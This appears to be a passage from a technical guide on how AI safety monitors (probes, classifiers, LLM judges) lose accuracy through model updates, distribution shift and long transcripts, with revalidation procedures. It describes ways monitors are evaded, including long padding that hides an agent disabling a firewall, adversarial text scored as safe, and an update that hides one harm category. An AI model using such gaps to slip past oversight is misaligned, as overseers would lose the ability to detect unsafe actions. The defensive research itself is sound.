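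Outside reviewers can judge a monitoring system better when they see more than the published results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the company's own report, so it did not independently measure the monitors' recall.

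## Loss of accuracy when models, users and transcripts change

An evaluator's recall and false-positive figures can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor. Drift is a change over time in models, users, transcripts or definitions that alters a monitor's error rates. It takes at least five forms.

Monitors can lose accuracy when the developer updates the monitored model. Activation probes are most at risk, because further training changes the internal vectors they take as input. A similarity monitor keeps the same encoder, so the scores of old transcripts don't change. But the new model may write differently, and if it explains less of what it is doing, a monitor that depends on those explanations will miss more unsafe behavior.

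The developer may also replace the encoder. The new embeddings' coordinates have no fixed relation to the old ones, so a classifier trained on the old embeddings needs retraining. A similarity monitor will run again once the developer re-embeds the reference examples, but the old threshold is no longer valid. If harmless texts scored about 0.3 with the old encoder and score about 0.6 with the new one, a threshold of 0.5 now flags most of them. The developer might not know about the change if a supplier updates a hosted encoder under the same name.

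In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated an embedding model update by adding noise to the embeddings of online comments while leaving a toxicity classifier unchanged. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who tracked confidence would have had little warning. But the noise was probably much larger than the paper states. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as turning an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates. Noise of that size has a length of about 0.6 and would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently.

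A monitor's false-positive rate can change when users or their tasks change, even if the monitor treats each kind of transcript as before. In the first example of error counting, the monitor flagged 75% of the 60 harmless transcripts about passwords and none of the other 840 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. If 120 of the 900 safe transcripts were about passwords, the rate would double to 10%.

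If unsafe behavior becomes more or less common but the kinds of transcript stay the same, a monitor's precision changes, while its recall and false-positive rate don't. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% scans a million transcripts. If 0.1% of them are unsafe, it raises 10,790 flags with a precision of 7.4%. If 0.2% are unsafe, it raises 11,580 flags with a precision of 13.8%. A rise in the false-positive rate to 1.08%, with prevalence still at 0.1%, would produce about the same number of flags, so an operator can't tell from the number of flags alone which change occurred.

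Finally, the developer may revise the definition of unsafe behavior. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 cases of credential misuse and 45 of 900 safe transcripts, and the developer then decides that accidental misuse no longer counts as unsafe. If 25 of the 100 cases were accidents and the monitor had flagged 20 of them, those 20 flags become false alarms. Recall is still 80% (60 of 75), but precision drops from 64% to 48%, even though the monitor's scores haven't changed.

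### How false alarms can double while AUROC stays the same

Suppose a monitor flags transcripts that score 0.80 or more. It flags 10 of 1,000 safe transcripts and 60 of 100 unsafe ones. Another 10 safe transcripts and 8 unsafe ones score between 0.75 and 0.80. An update to the model then raises every score by 0.05.

| Invented data | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe transcripts flagged | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
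| Unsafe transcripts flagged | 60 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Pairs in the right order (AUROC) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AUROC depends only on which transcript in each pair scores higher, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If an update lowered every score by 0.05 and the threshold stayed the same, the monitor would miss more unsafe transcripts, but its AUROC would not change.

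When the scores of safe transcripts shift toward the threshold, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor if the threshold is strict. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a false-positive rate of 1%, while doubling a rate of 5% takes a shift of 0.36.

### Frozen probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC after 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by that much in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Retraining the probes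 on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still represented what the probes detect, but in a different direction.

The invented example shows why AUROC could miss further damage. Shire and Kim (2026) tested for this damage in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a logistic regression probe on a model's internal vectors for 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set a threshold that flagged at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with a related public release without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cases. They excluded successive releases of Llama Guard because its list of hazards had changed along with the model.

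A case counted as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The first group was mostly base models replaced by their instruction-tuned versions, and the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. The second was mostly successive versions or training stages of instruction-tuned models, and the rate doubled in 2 of 9 cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

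| Update | False positives, relative to before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

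In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher than these averages imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. The last row is more worrying because the probe's recall halved while its false alarms nearly stopped, so a developer who relied only on user complaints would think the probe had improved.

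Shire and Kim then compared checks that a developer could run after an update without collecting new labels. They used 156 combinations of update and model layer from the first group.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false-positive rate doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |
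| Distribution of scores on harmless prompts changed | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which uses Duan's criteria, misses nearly everything because it never refers to the threshold. The next two checks rescore stored harmless prompts with the updated model. The simpler one counts how many reach the threshold. The other estimates that share from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming a bell curve, and computes

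$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

Here $T$ is the threshold, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the means before and after the update, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the corresponding standard deviations, and $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve above $z$. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.33, the monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the threshold is only 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate rises to 4.8%. $G$ is then nearly 5, and the check raises an alarm.

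A check on ordinary harmless prompts can miss a rise in false positives on topical neighbors, which are safe prompts that sound dangerous. After the Phi update, the probe flagged harmless prompts in the main test set 1.2 times as often as before, an increase small enough to count as undamaged. But it flagged the safe questions in XSTest, which are topical neighbors, 2.2 times as often. A developer should therefore store topical neighbors as a separate group and report their false positive rate separately.

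Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. Resetting doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the first Mistral update, recall ended at 35%, compared with 40% originally. Duan had proposed another method that needs no labels, which maps the new internal vectors back to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 damaged cases. When Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one of them left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

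The stored prompts also have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push it above almost all other scores. In the experiment, the monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting the threshold from live traffic makes it depend on how much of that traffic is harmful. One method adjusts the threshold after an update so that the same share of traffic scores above it as before. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the method raised the threshold to offset the extra harmful prompts, as if the scores had shifted.

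All of these tests used single prompts and open models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the updates in the first group were not chosen by a preset rule, so damage may be much more or less common in other settings. AUROC's weakness as a check comes from how it is calculated, so it also applies to larger models and to similarity monitors.

### Detecting a shift in the scores

A developer knows when a model update takes place, but users can change without notice. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm for this situation. It stores the first 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier as a reference and compares them with a sliding window of the same number of recent scores. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

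$$D=\max_x\left|\hat F_{\text{window}}(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.25, and $D$ is the largest gap anywhere. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

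The experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, for 800 tests. Each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, but a detection counted only if the first alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without a change triggered no alarm. Both conditions were met in 694 tests (86.8%). In the other 106, the first alarm came too early, the parallel stream also triggered an alarm, or both.

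False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with a million prompts a day, or 2,000 such streams, would get 40 to 190 false shift alarms daily.

With the smaller window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. It took 24 for a small DeBERTa classifier with jailbreaks and 86 for ShieldGemma with paraphrases. The slowest combination, at 94 prompts, was Llama Guard 3 with harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Leong suggests, but did not test, that Llama Guard's scores barely depend on such changes in wording. If so, detection was slow because the classifier is robust to them.

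A shift alarm by itself doesn't show that a monitor has lost validity. In this experiment, most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a good classifier should have given higher scores after the change. Leong says that the test measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Harmless variety can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed harmless chat, code and creative writing into the stream, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

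A monitor can also stop being valid without triggering an alarm. Leong switched the source to 22 harmful prompts whose added text made DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks receive the same scores as harmless text. Small changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation, about 20% of traffic had to change before the alarm caught 80% of the shifts, so a rise in misuse from 0.1% to 0.2% would go unnoticed.

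A developer should respond to a shift alarm by labeling a sample of the new transcripts. The labels can show whether the monitor's error rates have changed, which its scores alone can't show.

### Longer transcripts

Developers can anticipate longer transcripts, because agents are taking on longer tasks. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. They built the long attacks by placing requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between large collections of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

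| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
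| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The first two probes do only slightly worse than the others on short attacks but fail almost completely on long ones, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Taking the highest moving average catches the long attacks but also flags one in seven harmless long prompts. The fourth probe, which the team selected for further experiments, largely avoids both problems without being trained on long prompts. Training on them also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

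The selected probe solved the length problem but still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

LLM judges also get worse as transcripts get longer, as Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026). Coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. Martin and Roger put 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work before transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

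The position of the action mattered as well. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a judge without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Inserting a reminder after each tool call helped the judges notice obvious attacks, such as sending a user's data to an outside address, but not the subtler firewall cases with padding on both sides. Running the judge repeatedly as the transcript grew also helped, but took more computation. Newer models may do better, but their results on short transcripts are not enough to tell. In Xu's tests on leaks of personal data, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

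### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

New models can also misbehave in ways missing from the monitor's training data. Failures that were absent from a commercial guard model's training data are hard to find, so Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained their own guard models and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026).

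At a false-positive rate of 1%, a 9-billion-parameter guard model caught 90.8% of the familiar failures and an average of 31.3% of the unfamiliar ones. Among the unfamiliar failures, it caught 82.7% of attempts to control the user, but only 0.6% of lies about a missing or failed tool and none of the insecure code. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard had apparently learned to classify tool calls as safe.

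More varied training data helped with some failures, such as hidden tool use, but not with most. Feng and colleagues therefore added a novelty detector, which measures how far a conversation's internal vector $x$ lies from those of the safe training conversations:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of the safe conversations, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how they spread around it. With a single coordinate, $d$ is the number of standard deviations between a conversation and the average. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the guard's score raised average recall on unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 38.1%.

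The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations the team had translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data, that share fell to 7.6%, and recall on the other failures stayed the same. The correction is easy once a developer knows that the new group is harmless, but someone has to read the transcripts to find that out. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but the benchmark contains no unsafe ones in Swahili, and the guard might have missed those too.

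### Recalibration and revalidation

Recalibrating a monitor means choosing a new threshold that returns the false-positive rate to its target. Revalidating it means testing again whether its scores track the behavior it is meant to detect. Recalibration can hide a complete loss of validity. If the scores became random numbers, a developer could still find a threshold that flagged 1% of safe transcripts, but that threshold would also flag only 1% of unsafe ones.

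The following procedure covers both:

1. **Freeze a record.** The developer saves the encoder version, splitting rule, reference examples, threshold and written definition, along with labeled transcripts and their scores. Ordinary harmless transcripts, topical neighbors and each type of unsafe behavior form separate groups. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 50 of 5,000, it narrows to 0.8% to 1.3%. Nobody outside a small trusted group should be able to add to these sets.
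2. **Rerun the stored cases after every update.** For an activation probe, the developer passes the stored texts through the updated model. This would be pointless for a similarity monitor with an unchanged encoder, because the scores would be identical. There the developer has to give the new model the same tasks and have people label the transcripts it produces.
3. **Resample real traffic.** Reviewers label random transcripts from both sides of the threshold, with extra samples from new tools, new languages and the longest sessions. They should do this on a fixed schedule as well as after an alarm, because some drift sets off no alarm.
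4. **Relabel after a change of definition.** Reviewers reconsider every stored transcript that the changed clause could affect, including the monitor's reference examples.
5. **Recalibrate, then measure recall.** The developer resets the threshold on recent harmless transcripts and checks recall separately for each type of unsafe behavior.

Measuring a monitor's performance separately for each category of harm can reveal a failure limited to one category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who uses a model update to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, and neither AUROC nor the estimated false-positive rate revealed those successes. A check on 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category caught all three, but the researchers designed it after seeing the attack.

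A full repeat means returning to the written definition and rerunning the topic-only baseline, the matched examples and the comparison with fresh labels. The table gives a reasonable minimum response to each event.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer quantizes the monitored model | Rerun the stored cases |
| The developer retrains or replaces the monitored model | Full repeat for an activation probe; new transcripts and labels for a text monitor, with a full repeat if error rates change |
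| The encoder changes | Full repeat |
| New users, languages, tools or much longer sessions appear | Label a sample of them, with a full repeat if error rates differ |
| Unsafe behavior becomes more or less common | Recalculate precision and the number of reviewers needed |
| The definition gains or loses a clause | Relabel, with a full repeat if it now covers new behavior |
| A shift alarm sounds | Label a sample before changing the threshold |
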